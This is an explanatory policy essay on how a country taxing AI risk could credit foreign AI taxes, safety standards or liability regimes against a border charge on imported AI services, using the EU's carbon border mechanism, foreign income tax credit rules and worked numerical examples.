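# Crediting foreign AI safety regimes against border charges on AI services

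## What is a border charge on AI services, and why credit foreign rules against it?

A border charge on AI services is a levy that a country would collect when its residents buy AI services from abroad. The country would tax its own developers for the dangers their AI models create and charge foreign developers who sell into its market a matching sum. A credit reduces that sum for burdens the foreign developer already bears at home, such as a tax it has paid or safety rules it must obey.

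The domestic half of the arrangement is an AI risk tax, which makes developers pay for the expected harm their models impose on other people. The reasoning goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described how markets fail when people who profit from an activity leave part of its cost to others. Economists now call such a cost an externality, and a tax equal to it gives whoever causes it a reason to reduce it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies the idea to a long list of AI harms, from higher electricity bills near data centres to catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means severe and irreversible damage, for instance from a loss of human control over an AI system or from its use to make biological weapons. Companies collect the gains from building the most advanced models, while the risk falls on everybody, including people not yet born, so companies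 have little reason to consider it when deciding how large a model to build or when to release it. Faivre and Cen concede that any figure for the probability and size of such a disaster is speculative.

### What the tax would measure

Nobody can measure expected harm directly, so a government would probably tax something measurable in its place. The quantity it uses to calculate the charge is called the tax base. The choice of tax base matters because the burden of foreign rules is easiest to credit when both countries measure the same thing.

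One candidate for the tax base is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into producing a model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the number of arithmetic operations a company uses, electricity and carbon emissions as possible bases for a corrective tax. A compute tax applies before any sale, so it covers models that a company keeps for its own use. But it is crude, because two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in danger, and a developer owes the same amount whether or not it has tested its model. If a law taxes only models above some size, Faivre and Cen expect companies to restructure to avoid the threshold.

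A token tax is instead charged on use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers commonly bill by them. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens sold does not cover the training of new models. It may also be unstable. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two consecutive years, so a fixed tax per token would soon far exceed the price of the service, and a tax that fell with the price would raise very little.

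Revenue is simpler to audit, but it tracks commercial success. For the dangers of very large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits, since such taxes fall on the firms that gain most, but they acknowledge that these taxes do not price any particular harm. The usual refinements of revenue taxes do not help much either. In Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood would distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses buy as productive investment. That distinction is sensible for a tax meant to raise money, but it is hard to see why it should matter for a tax on catastrophic risk.

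The base closest to the charge's purpose is estimated residual risk, the expected harm that remains after a developer's safeguards. Safety work would then lower the bill directly. But somebody has to produce the estimate and defend it against a company with a large sum at stake. Faivre and Cen discuss a simpler, related option, a lower tax for systems that score well on public safety benchmarks, but they warn that a firm might score well while changing little about the underlying danger.

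### Why an importer would charge foreign services

A tax on AI in one country gives developers a reason to move their work to a country without one. This movement is called leakage, and AI seems prone to it because a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in others. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports the Tax Foundation's warning that two US Senate proposals on data centres could drive investment overseas. Leddy also reports a Cato Institute commentator's prediction that blocking data centres in the United States would have much the same effect. Both predictions come from critics, and AI taxes are too new to show how much activity would move.

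Critics cited by The AI Daily Brief describe a token tax on American providers as a subsidy to foreign ones, because business customers would send their requests abroad. A border charge would remove the foreign providers' advantage, at least for customers in the taxing country.

Some AI taxes don't need a border charge. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a surcharge at the point of sale, which foreign and domestic sellers would presumably both owe. But a domestic tax on production, such as a tax on training compute, would miss models trained abroad. To charge for these at the border, the importer has to work out what the foreign developer would have owed for training its model and assign part of that sum to the imported services. The EU does something similar for goods with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the emissions embedded in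 certain imports.

Services don't pass through customs, but tax authorities already have ways to tax them. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, describes how value-added tax, a general tax on consumption, applies to digital services from abroad. The law treats the service as supplied where the customer is. The foreign seller registers and pays through a simplified procedure, a business customer accounts for the tax itself, or the online platform that handles the sale collects it. A border charge on AI could use the same methods. Some countries also levy digital services taxes, which take a share of a company's gross revenue from local users. Hebous and colleagues find that countries with these taxes import fewer digital services, which suggests that customers bear at least part of the cost. Customers would probably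 bear part of an AI border charge as well.

The charge does not cover a dangerous model that a foreign developer trains and uses only inside the company, because nothing is sold across the border. Carbon charges also miss goods that never leave their country of origin, but an AI developer's most powerful model may be one it does not sell.

### AI taxes in late 2026

In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that no AI tax bill had reached the US Congress, but several followed over the summer. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI to issue new shares until the US Treasury held half of their equity. The bill uses compute only to define which models count. Developing or selling a model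 that took at least 10^25 operations to train is an "AI service". Companies would give up the same share of equity however far their models exceeded that threshold. The section that imposes the tax has no border adjustment and no credit for foreign taxes.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which three House Democrats introduced on 6 August, comes closer to the bases a risk tax might use. Companies would pay on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% and climb as unemployment rises above 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). For open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, the company that deploys the model would pay if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg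 Casar, 2026). The rate depends on the labour market, not on how dangerous a model is.

Other American proposals concern data centres. Leddy describes a draft from Senator Ron Wyden for a tax on the gross receipts of their operators, and a House bill that would charge one cent for each kilowatt-hour they use. Virginia's legislature has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity. Bloomberg Government quotes Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, who called in 2024 for an AI tax across Europe and admitted he was unsure how to design it.

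*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published in October, is the fullest catalogue and is also American. It sorts the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and capital or consumption in general. Neither the list nor the bills above include a tax on catastrophic AI risk or a matching charge on imported AI services. The only entry in the list that explicitly concerns the border is a tariff or export fee on AI chips. A survey of American options could easily miss a proposal made elsewhere, however. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) raises the general idea, naming the specific harms of AI as one of three broad purposes for which Congress could use its taxing power.

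Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that people are debating "which tax?" before settling what lawmakers want to achieve. This is a practical problem for a credit, because an importing country cannot tell whether a foreign rule has already dealt with a harm until it specifies in its own law which harm it is charging for. If the charge is meant to pay for lost jobs, a foreign rule on testing models for biological weapons earns no credit, however strict it is.

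### Reasons for a credit, and the importer's doubts

If the importing and exporting countries both tax catastrophic risk and neither gives a credit, the developer pays twice for the same danger. When each tax equals the expected harm, the developer pays double that amount and may withdraw services whose benefits exceed the harm. Faivre and Cen raise this concern about environmental harms, which a new AI tax might cover even though green taxes already do. Hebous and colleagues expect the risk of double taxation to grow for cross-border services in general if countries keep adding their own levies without an agreement. Neither work discusses a credit for AI risk taxes, but the same reasoning applies.

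The argument that a credit prevents double charging applies here too, but only to the extent that the two taxes price the same harm to the same people. A catastrophe from AI might harm people in both countries. If each country's tax covers only the expected harm to its own residents, the two payments add up to the full cost and nobody has paid twice.

The other reason for a credit is to reward governments that regulate. If the border charge stays the same whatever the exporting country does, that country's government gains nothing at the border by regulating. With a credit, a government that taxes its developers can keep money that would otherwise go to the importer, while the developers pay roughly the same amount either way. The importer also benefits, because the developer's home government can inspect and tax models that never leave the company, which the border charge misses. Faivre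 and Cen note more generally that leakage shrinks when several jurisdictions adopt a tax together.

Importers still have good reason to be cautious. Credits of any kind make a tax harder to define and enforce, as Faivre and Cen note, and give firms something to game and lobby for. A foreign government could also win a discount for its national champions by passing a law that looks strict and enforcing it lightly. Even a tax law passed in good faith can be a poor guide to what companies pay. Ramzanali cites ITEP figures that put Meta's effective US federal income tax rate at 3.6% and Amazon's at 1.4%, compared with the statutory rate of 21%.

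Crediting a foreign tax also affects which government receives the money. Faivre and Cen give three purposes for an AI tax: to change behaviour, to compensate those who bear the costs, and to pay for oversight. A tax that a developer pays to its own government may serve the first purpose for the whole world, but it gives the importing country no money for the other two. A country that wants its border charge to fund its own safety inspectors will therefore be less willing to give up revenue by crediting the foreign tax.

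### One developer at the border

Suppose a foreign developer trains a model with enough compute that a domestic rival would owe 80 million dollars in risk tax. The developer makes a fifth of its sales in the importing country, so that country assigns a fifth of the tax to those sales and charges 16 million dollars. The developer's home country also taxes training compute and collected 50 million dollars for the same model, of which a fifth, or 10 million, is for the same sales.

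The importer could fully exempt the developer because its home country taxes AI risk, whatever the rate. The developer would then pay nothing at the border and 10 million in total, 6 million less than the importer's tax. With no credit, it would pay the full 16 million at the border on top of the 10 million at home, or 26 million in total. A partial credit for the home tax would reduce the border charge to 6 million and the total to 16 million, the same as the tax on an equal share of a domestic rival's model.

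Now suppose the home government quietly returns 7 of the 10 million as a subsidy for computing. If the developer were credited for the 10 million on the receipt, it would pay only 9 million in total, net of the subsidy. Crediting only the 3 million it paid after the subsidy raises the border charge to 13 million and restores the total of 16 million. The credit should therefore be based on the effective price, which is the foreign tax paid per unit of the tax base after refunds, exemptions and free allowances.

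The credit is harder to calculate if the home country has no tax and relies on a standard, a binding rule that requires safety measures but charges nothing for the risk that remains. Say the developer spent 10 million dollars on tests and security to comply. How much risk that removed is uncertain. A full exemption would treat compliance as equivalent to paying the whole charge, which an importing country would be unlikely to grant without an equivalence determination, a formal decision that the foreign regime achieves results comparable to its own. Giving no credit would ignore whatever harm the rule prevents. A partial credit requires putting a value on the rule, with no tax receipt to base it on. Standards also vary widely in what they require. A US draft law that PYMNTS describes would have developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the government. These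 duties produce information but leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to the company.

Or the home country might rely on liability, the duty to compensate people after harm has occurred. The developer may then have paid nothing when the border charge falls due. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that lawsuits over the development of the most advanced models are much rarer when no grievous harm has occurred. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company careful, but it works least well for the largest disasters, where damages could exceed everything the company owns. The importer would have no payment to set against the 16 million dollars unless the home country also required developers to carry insurance. It could then use the premium as a starting point for the credit.

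## How is a tax already paid abroad credited?

A foreign tax is the easiest burden to credit, because the developer has a receipt for it and the importer can subtract the amount paid from the border charge. No country has yet done this for AI risk, but the EU has detailed rules for doing it with carbon. Under CBAM, a company that imports goods such as steel or cement must hand over one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making them. The price of a certificate follows the price of an allowance in the EU's emissions trading system, where European factories need an allowance for every tonne they emit. The EU used to shield its industry from competitors with lower carbon costs by giving it free allowances, and Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the EU created CBAM to replace them.

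Article 9 of the CBAM Regulation allows an importer to hand over fewer certificates if the producer has "effectively paid" a carbon price abroad. Any rebate or compensation therefore reduces the claim. The article leaves the method to the European Commission, which published a draft on 13 May 2026 for a four-week consultation, according to the lawyers Bledsoe, Brisson and colleagues (2026). The final text, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498, appeared on 16 November.

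### Which foreign payments count

The European Commission counts about 80 carbon pricing schemes in 95 jurisdictions, so it needed general tests to sort them. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes the final tests. An importer may claim a deduction for a carbon tax, levy or fee and for payments under a mandatory trading scheme. The scheme must bind producers and apply to exported goods as well as goods sold at home.

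The first condition excludes voluntary payments. China, for example, runs a voluntary carbon market alongside its mandatory one (刘, 2026, *企业绿色转型进行时*). A company that buys credits on the voluntary market would presumably get no reduction in its EU border charge.

The condition on exports prevents two kinds of abuse. A government could exempt its exporters and so collect nothing on the goods that reach Europe. It could also tax only exports to the EU, collecting money that would otherwise go to Europe while its producers paid nothing for the pollution from goods made for their home market. American tax law calls a similar device a soak-up tax, meaning a levy that a country imposes only to the extent that the taxpayer can credit it elsewhere. US Treasury regulations refuse to credit such taxes. The AI equivalent would be a risk tax only on models sold to the importing country, which could refuse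 to credit it for the same reason.

Taşkın (2026) reports in *Türkiye'nin emisyon ticaret sistemi AB'nin karbon tüzüğünde yer aldı* that an annex lists the schemes that pass. Haas says these include schemes from China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Listing means only that payments under a scheme can be credited. The amount credited depends on what each producer paid.

Under the CBAM Regulation, as published by EUR-Lex, the EU fully exempts a country's goods only if the EU's emissions trading system applies there or the country has fully linked its own system to it. The country must also charge the carbon price on the goods without more generous rebates than the EU gives its own producers. In linked systems, companies can use either side's allowances, so the two prices converge and leave little difference to charge for. The United Kingdom may soon move from a credit to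 an exemption, since the Commission announced in *Negotiations finalised to link EU and UK Emissions Trading Systems* (2026) that talks on a link had concluded.

### From a payment to a smaller bill

Haas lists what an importer must subtract from the foreign price: free allowances, exemptions, reduced tax rates, refunds and any other compensation. The core formula is short:

effective price per tonne = (carbon price paid − refunds and other compensation) ÷ tonnes emitted

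If the calculation starts from the money a producer spent, free allowances are already excluded because the producer spent nothing on them, and deducting their value would subtract them twice. If it starts from the market price multiplied by all the producer's emissions, the value of the free allowances must be subtracted.

The importer then turns the money into certificates. It converts foreign currency at an annual exchange rate that the Commission publishes and divides by the average certificate price for the year:

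certificates saved = effective price × tonnes in the imported goods ÷ average certificate price

Suppose a factory's exports to the EU account for 10,000 tonnes of emissions, and its government gives it free allowances for 9,000 of them. The factory buys allowances for the other 1,000 tonnes at the market price of 12 euros each and later receives a rebate of 2,000 euros, so it pays 10,000 euros net, or 1 euro per tonne. Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, gives the certificate price for the third quarter of 2026 as 82.32 euros. If that were also the annual average, crediting the net price paid would save the importer about 121 of 10,000 certificates. If the EU instead credited the market price of 12 euros on every tonne, the importer would save about 1,458.

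The actual bill in 2026 would be less than 10,000 certificates, because the EU also reduces what importers owe to account for the free allowances that European producers still receive. An AI border charge would need the same adjustment. If the importing country gave its own developers rebates on their risk tax but charged foreign developers the full rate, it would be comparing the foreign tax after rebates with its own tax before rebates.

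### China's free allowances

Recognition of a foreign carbon price can earn exporters little credit, as China's case shows. In September 2026 Liu still described Chinese exporters as paying twice, because the EU did not yet recognise China's carbon pricing. The EU recognised it two months later, but Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026) reports that companies can deduct only what they spend on allowances, with no deduction for those they receive free. China's national market has given out most of its allowances free since it opened in 2021, and a factory that receives as many as it needs has an effective carbon price of zero.

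Chinese exporters have a reasonable economic objection to this. A factory with free allowances can sell the ones it does not use, so each tonne of emissions it cuts earns it the full market price, even if it has never paid for a tonne. On this view, the EU credits the average payment but ignores the gain from cutting one more tonne, which is what motivates a producer to cut emissions.

The objection has less force when a factory's free allowances grow with its output, as they do in China. The factory then has a reason to make each tonne of steel more cleanly but little reason to make less of it. It also has lower total costs than a European competitor that pays for every tonne, and CBAM exists to remove that advantage. An importing government that worried mainly about competition would therefore credit what foreign companies pay, while one that cared only about their behaviour might also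 give some credit for the marginal price.

The same question would arise for AI if a government taxed training compute but exempted the first large block of it. Developers would pay the full rate on each additional unit but little overall. Under the EU's method, the importer would credit the small amount paid.

### Proof and defaults

To claim a price it has actually paid, a foreign producer fills in the Commission's electronic template and supplies evidence. According to Haas, this evidence includes verified emissions, payment records, allowance transactions and details of any compensation. A certifier must then check it with "reasonable assurance", the higher of two standard levels in auditing. This means gathering enough evidence to conclude that the figures are right, whereas the lower level requires only that the certifier found no sign of error. Article 9 requires the certifier to be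 independent of the importer and of the exporting country's authorities.

Importers that cannot or do not want to get this evidence can use a default carbon price published by the Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (European Parliament and Council, 2025), which amended CBAM, allows certified claims only for goods declared with actual emissions, so an importer that relies on the Commission's default emissions figures must also use the default price. This restriction makes sense because the effective price is the payment divided by tonnes of emissions, and an exact payment is of little use when nobody has measured the tonnes.

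An AI importer could copy the rule. If a developer declined to disclose how much compute it had used, the importer would estimate the compute and apply a published default for the developer's home country. If the default were set cautiously, developers that had actually paid the tax would have a reason to open their records. An AI certifier could check tax receipts more easily than the compute or the compensation. It would need access to data-centre logs to check the compute, and it might need documents that the home government prefers to keep private to find every form of compensation.

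Crediting is harder when a company meets part of its obligation by paying for improvements elsewhere. Some carbon schemes accept international credits under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which represent emission cuts in another country. According to Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM* (2026), the May draft let such credits cover up to 10% of reported emissions and gave any above that a carbon price of zero. The European Parliament's environment committee called even this limited use "premature and counterproductive". An AI tax could raise the same dispute if it let developers fund outside safety research instead of paying the tax, since the research might not make the exported model any safer.

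EU lawmakers are still revising CBAM. On 1 December 2026, the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen it (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026).

### What income tax adds

CBAM's deduction has barely begun to operate, but countries have credited foreign income taxes for more than a century. They have had to decide how much relief to give and how to stop companies from exploiting it.

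One choice is between a credit and a deduction. A credit subtracts the foreign tax from the domestic tax, while a deduction subtracts it from the taxable profit, as a business expense. If a company earns 100 dollars abroad, pays 20 in foreign tax and faces a 25% rate at home, a credit leaves it owing 5 dollars at home, for a total of 25. With a deduction, it owes 25% of the remaining 80 dollars, or 20, for a total of 40. Each dollar of foreign tax reduces the domestic tax by a dollar under the credit but by only 25 cents under the deduction. CBAM gives a credit in this sense, although the EU calls it a deduction.

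The argument for giving a deduction rather than a full credit is that tax paid to a foreign treasury doesn't benefit the country giving the relief. This matters more for border charges on AI services than for income tax. Income tax credits usually go to a country's own companies for taxes they have paid abroad, whereas a country importing AI services would give relief to foreign companies for taxes they have paid at home. Its own customers would gain only to the extent that developers passed the savings on. But with only a deduction, a developer from a country that taxes AI risk would pay more than a domestic rival for the same risk.

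A second choice is whether to cap the credit at the importer's rate. The United States set no cap when it introduced its foreign tax credit in 1918. Companies that paid high taxes abroad could use the surplus to cancel tax on their American profits, and Congress added a limit in 1921. A company can now credit foreign tax only up to the US tax on its foreign income. Without a cap, a foreign government could raise its tax and leave the importing country's treasury to pay for it.

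When a credit is capped, the tax authority usually does not refund the excess, though it may let the company use it in another year. US law generally allows a company to carry unused credits back one year and forward ten. A similar rule for an AI border charge would help a developer that owes tax at home in a different year from the charge abroad. It would also weaken the charge on future models if a developer could save up credits from a year of unusually high tax.

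The effect of the cap depends on whether companies may pool taxes from several countries. Suppose a developer sells two models trained in different countries, each with a border charge of 16 million dollars. It has paid 22 million in creditable tax on the first and 4 million on the second. If the importing country applies the cap to each model separately, the developer owes nothing on the first and 12 million on the second. If the developer can pool the taxes, it credits 26 million against 32 million in charges and owes 6 million, because the surplus tax paid on the first model offsets half of what it would otherwise owe on the second.

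Countries differ on whether to pool taxes paid in different foreign countries when limiting the credit. The United States has used per-country limits in some periods and an overall limit in others, and since 1976 it has had an overall limit within broad categories of income. The global minimum tax, which dozens of countries now apply, sets a 15% minimum rate on the profits of large multinational companies, calculated country by country. For a charge on risk, treating each model separately is easier to defend, because overpaying for one model does not reduce the danger from another.

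Under income tax, governments can also change the result by changing the form of a refund. The minimum tax generally treats a government benefit that a company can collect in cash within four years as extra income, while it treats one that the company can use only to reduce its tax as a lower tax payment. If a company with a profit of 100 dollars pays 15 in tax and gets 10 back, its effective rate is 13.6% (15 out of 110) in the first case and 5% (5 out of 100) in the second, although it ends up with the same amount of money. If an importer subtracted only items labelled "refund", governments would have a reason to use another label.

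American law on foreign tax credits uses a broader test. It disregards foreign tax to the extent that the foreign government uses that tax to subsidise the taxpayer and calculates the subsidy from the tax or the tax base. The next example applies this idea of a linked grant.

### A worked case for AI

Suppose the importing and exporting countries both tax training compute, measured in units of 10^24 operations, and a foreign developer has used 400 units to train a model. The importing country charges its own developers $160,000 per unit, so a domestic rival would owe $64 million for a model of this size. The foreign developer has paid $60 million in risk tax at home, but its government then returned $20 million as a grant calculated from the developer's taxed compute. A quarter of the model's sales are to customers in the importing country.

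| | Whole model | Importer's quarter | Per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer's risk tax | $64 million | $16 million | $160,000 |
| Foreign tax on the receipt | $60 million | $15 million | $150,000 |
| Linked grant | $20 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Foreign tax after the grant | $40 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Due at the border | | $6 million | $60,000 |

The border charge before any credit is 16 million dollars. The credit is 10 million, a quarter of the 40 million that the developer paid after the grant, which leaves 6 million due.

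The importer applies the same 25% to the charge and to the foreign tax. If it charged for a quarter of the model but credited the whole 40 million of home tax, the credit would cancel the charge. Other importing countries could then credit the same 40 million, and a single payment at home would cancel the developer's charges in all of them. Splitting the tax according to each country's sales avoids this as long as the importers agree on how to measure those sales. They might not, since one subscription can cover offices in several countries.

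Two home taxes with the same headline rate could give very different credits. Suppose the exporting country also charged 160,000 dollars per unit but exempted the first 300 units of every model. The developer would pay for 100 units, or 16 million dollars, which is an effective price of 40,000 dollars for each of its 400 units. The credit on the importing country's quarter of the units would be 4 million dollars, leaving 12 million due. If the importing country gave its own developers the same exemption, however, the charge would also be 4 million and nothing would be due.

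An importing jurisdiction would also have to decide which training runs belong to an exported model. CBAM has a comparable problem with precursors, which are materials such as iron that go into a finished product. Haas reports that a carbon price paid on precursors' emissions can be credited. AI developers often use an unsold large model to generate training data for a smaller one they sell. If the border charge included part of the large model's compute, it would be consistent to credit the same part of the tax paid on it. A developer should not get credit for the large model's tax if the border charge covers only the small model.

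### When the two taxes use different bases

The calculation above works because both governments base their charges on compute. Now suppose the exporting country instead taxes the revenue a model earns, and the developer again pays 40 million dollars after refunds, but in four annual payments of 10 million.

The credit depends first on which revenue the home country taxes. If it taxes only sales to its own residents, the developer has paid nothing on its exports. The importing country, following CBAM's condition on exported goods, would give no credit and collect the full 16 million. If the home country taxes worldwide revenue at one rate, a quarter of the tax falls on sales to the importing country, and the total credit can reach 10 million.

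The developer can still lose most of the credit if the two taxes fall due at different times. If the importer collects its 16 million in the first year, the developer can credit only the 2.5 million of home tax it pays that year, so it owes 13.5 million at the border. It pays another 7.5 million at home over the next three years, with no border charge left to credit it against. In total it pays 23.5 million on services for which a domestic rival would owe 16 million. The importer could avoid this by collecting 4 million a year for four years. After the credit, the developer would owe the importer 1.5 million a year, or 6 million in total, the same as in the first case.

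Even when the amounts can be matched, the importer must check whether the two taxes are for the same thing. Income tax law tends to be strict about this. The United States gives companies no credit for digital services taxes, because it does not regard a levy on gross revenue as an income tax. CBAM is similarly strict. Its regulation defines a carbon price as an amount calculated on greenhouse gases, so an ordinary fuel duty would not normally qualify, even though it makes burning coal or oil more expensive.

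It would be sensible for an importer to credit a foreign AI tax only if the foreign law names severe risk as the harm it taxes and the payment rises with some plausible measure of that risk, such as compute. The importer could then credit the money without converting one tax base into the other. Requiring identical bases would be too narrow, because nobody has found a base that measures catastrophic risk well and two governments could choose different ones in good faith. But a rule that credited every tax on AI companies would be too broad, since an importer that charges for catastrophic risk could reasonably refuse to credit the House Democrats' proposed token tax, whose rates follow unemployment.

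### When the state owns the developer

A tax is a weaker incentive when the government that collects it also owns the company. If a state wholly owns a developer and taxes it 40 million dollars, the developer may have 40 million less to pay out in dividends, but the state has received the same sum as tax. The managers might still try to reduce the tax if the government judges them on profit after tax, but otherwise the tax may not affect what they do.

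The owner can also return the money in ways that don't look like a refund, such as buying new shares, lending cheaply or accepting a smaller dividend. Suppose that, on top of its 20 million grant, the state-owned developer in the worked case receives 30 million in new capital on terms no private investor would offer. If the importer ignores the capital, the credit stays at 10 million and 6 million is due. If it counts the whole injection as compensation, the developer has paid only 10 million net, so the credit falls to 2.5 million and the amount due rises to 13.5 million.

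Under World Trade Organization subsidy rules, a government's purchase of shares counts as a benefit to the company only if the decision is inconsistent with the usual practice of private investors. The benefit is then only the favourable part of the terms, which may be less than the full sum. One weakness of this test for AI is that private investors have put very large sums into loss-making AI companies, so a generous state investment may be hard to tell from an ordinary one.

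A government may also sell something to the company it taxes. In 1950 Saudi Arabia introduced an income tax on Aramco, then an American-owned oil company, and the US Treasury let Aramco credit the payments against its US tax. If Saudi Arabia had raised its royalty instead, Aramco could only have deducted the payments, because a royalty is a price for oil. US regulations now require a company that pays a levy to a government and receives a specific economic benefit in return to show how much of the payment is tax. The same problem could arise for a developer that gets chips, electricity or data from the state. Part of its "risk tax" might be the price of the computing power it uses, and that part should not be credited.

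Leaving the formula unchanged and asking state-owned developers for more evidence would be fairer than reducing their credit in proportion to the state's share of the company. They would provide audited accounts of their dealings with the state, including capital, loans and supplies, and the default price would apply to any company that did not. A proportional reduction would be easy to calculate but hard to justify, because it would penalise a developer whose government owned shares and took only a normal return on them. Other countries could also apply the rule to the importing country's own firms. Under Senator Sanders's bill, the US Treasury would own half of each of the largest American AI companies, and a foreign importer using this rule would halve their credits for any American risk tax.

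## How can a safety rule be compared with a tax?

A developer under a standard usually pays less than a taxed developer for the same level of safety. Both pay for their safeguards, but the taxed developer also pays tax on the residual risk. Keen, Parry and Roaf describe the same gap in climate policy in *Border Carbon Adjustments* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. A carbon price makes a factory pay to cut its emissions and also pay for every tonne it still emits, whereas a regulation that achieves the same cut makes it pay only for the cut.

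Suppose a model would carry 100 units of risk if its developer took no precautions. Each unit is a fixed amount of expected harm, and all sums are in millions of dollars. The importing country taxes residual risk at 2 per unit. Removing *a* units of risk costs *a*² ÷ 40, so each unit costs more to remove than the last. Removing one more unit costs about *a* ÷ 20, which reaches the tax rate of 2 when the developer has removed 40 units. Until then, removing a unit costs less than paying tax on it. A domestic developer therefore spends 40 on safeguards and pays 120 in tax on the other 60 units, a total of 160.

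A foreign developer with the same costs sells only to the importing country. Its own government has no risk tax but requires the same 40-unit cut, so the developer spends 40. Without a border charge, it would pay a quarter of what its domestic rival pays for an equally safe model.

Keen and colleagues conclude that concern about competition gives an importing country no reason to exempt a foreign producer in this position. But the environmental reason for charging the producer is weaker than usual, because production that moves abroad is as clean as the production it replaces. In the AI example, a customer who switched to the foreign developer would still get a model with 60 units of residual risk.

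The foreign developer's cost advantage shrinks as safety requirements tighten. If the tax were 4 per unit, the domestic developer would remove 80 units, spend 160 on safeguards and pay 80 in tax. A foreign developer under an equally demanding standard would spend the same 160 but pay no tax, so its costs would be two-thirds of the domestic developer's.

### Three credits for the same standard

Suppose the importer starts from a gross charge of 200, the tax on all 100 units of initial risk, and credits the 40 that the developer spent to comply. The developer then owes 160 at the border and pays 200 in total, which is 40 more than its domestic rival pays. This credit is too small because the safeguards cost 40 but prevented 80 of harm by removing 40 units of risk.

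The importer could instead treat the standard's shadow price as a foreign tax rate, but this would give the developer too large a credit. The shadow price is the cost of removing only the last unit of risk that the standard requires the developer to remove. That cost is 2, the same as the importer's tax, so the two countries seem to price risk equally and the developer owes nothing at the border. But applying the shadow price to all 100 units gives the developer a credit of 200, when it spent only 40 and paid nothing for the 60 units that remain.

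The importer could instead charge only for residual risk. The developer would then owe 2 on each of the 60 remaining units of risk, or 120, and its total would be 160, the same as its rival's. This gives the developer an implicit credit of 80 against the gross charge. A standard is therefore worth the amount of risk it removes multiplied by the importer's own tax rate.

### Looser, stricter and wasteful standards

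The three methods differ even more when the foreign standard does not match the importer's tax. The table adds a looser standard, a stricter one and a wasteful one that makes the developer spend 4 on each of only 10 units. The developer is assumed to do only what its home government requires, and the shadow-price credit cannot exceed the gross charge. The last three columns give the amount due at the border, with the developer's total burden in brackets.

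| Foreign standard | Risk removed | Cost of safeguards | Compliance cost credited | Shadow price credited | Residual risk charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the tax | 40 | 40 | 160 (200) | 0 (40) | 120 (160) |
| Looser | 20 | 10 | 190 (200) | 100 (110) | 160 (170) |
| Stricter | 60 | 90 | 110 (200) | 0 (90) | 80 (170) |
| Wasteful | 10 | 40 | 160 (200) | 0 (40) | 180 (220) |

If the importer credits compliance costs, the developer's total is 200 in every row. Each extra dollar of compliance cost reduces the border charge by a dollar, so the developer has no reason to keep that cost down, and the importer's treasury ends up paying for the foreign rule. The wasteful standard gets the same credit as one that removes four times as much risk.

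The shadow-price credit rewards waste even more. The wasteful standard costs 4 per unit, so it looks twice as demanding as the importer's tax and cancels the whole charge, even though 90 units of risk remain. A shadow price can be high because a government requires a lot of safety or because it has chosen an expensive way to get a little.

Of the three charges, only the charge on residual risk always falls when the exported model is safer, but it does not always equalise total costs. Under either the looser or the stricter standard, the foreign developer pays 170, which is 10 more than its rival, because its government has made it remove less or more risk than would be cheapest under the tax. Keen and colleagues derive a charge that would remove this difference, which in the example would be 150 under the looser standard and 70 under the stricter one. They note that an ordinary charge on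 remaining emissions is somewhat higher than needed to equalise costs. The difference seems acceptable for a charge meant to price risk, since an importer has little reason to compensate a developer for its own government's choices.

The developer under the looser standard can also avoid the extra 10 by voluntarily removing another 20 units of risk, which would add 30 to its safeguard spending and save 40 at the border. This incentive weakens if the importing country is only a small part of its market. Safeguards usually protect the whole model, but a country with a quarter of the developer's sales would charge for only a quarter of the risk, or 0.5 per unit. Removing the next unit costs about 1, so the developer would do no more than its home government required.

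### Tax bases that ignore safeguards

If a border charge is based on residual risk, a foreign standard that makes an AI service safer lowers the charge without any separate credit. Boute (2024), in *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries*, makes the same argument about the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM): importers pay for the actual emissions in their goods, so a foreign rule that makes a steelworks cleaner already lowers their bill. Boute is responding to critics who say CBAM ignores foreign regulation because it credits only carbon prices.

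The same defence is not available for a charge on training compute, tokens or revenue, because safeguards reduce none of these. Faivre and Cen note that corrective taxes work poorly when a government cannot base them on everything that affects expected harm, and safeguards are a major factor here.

Suppose the importer taxes compute, and the tax on this model is 200 whatever its developer does about safety. A domestic developer with no safeguards pays 200. The foreign developer, which has spent 40 to meet its home standard, pays 240 in total for a safer model. A credit of 80 for the 40 units it removed would reduce its total to 160.

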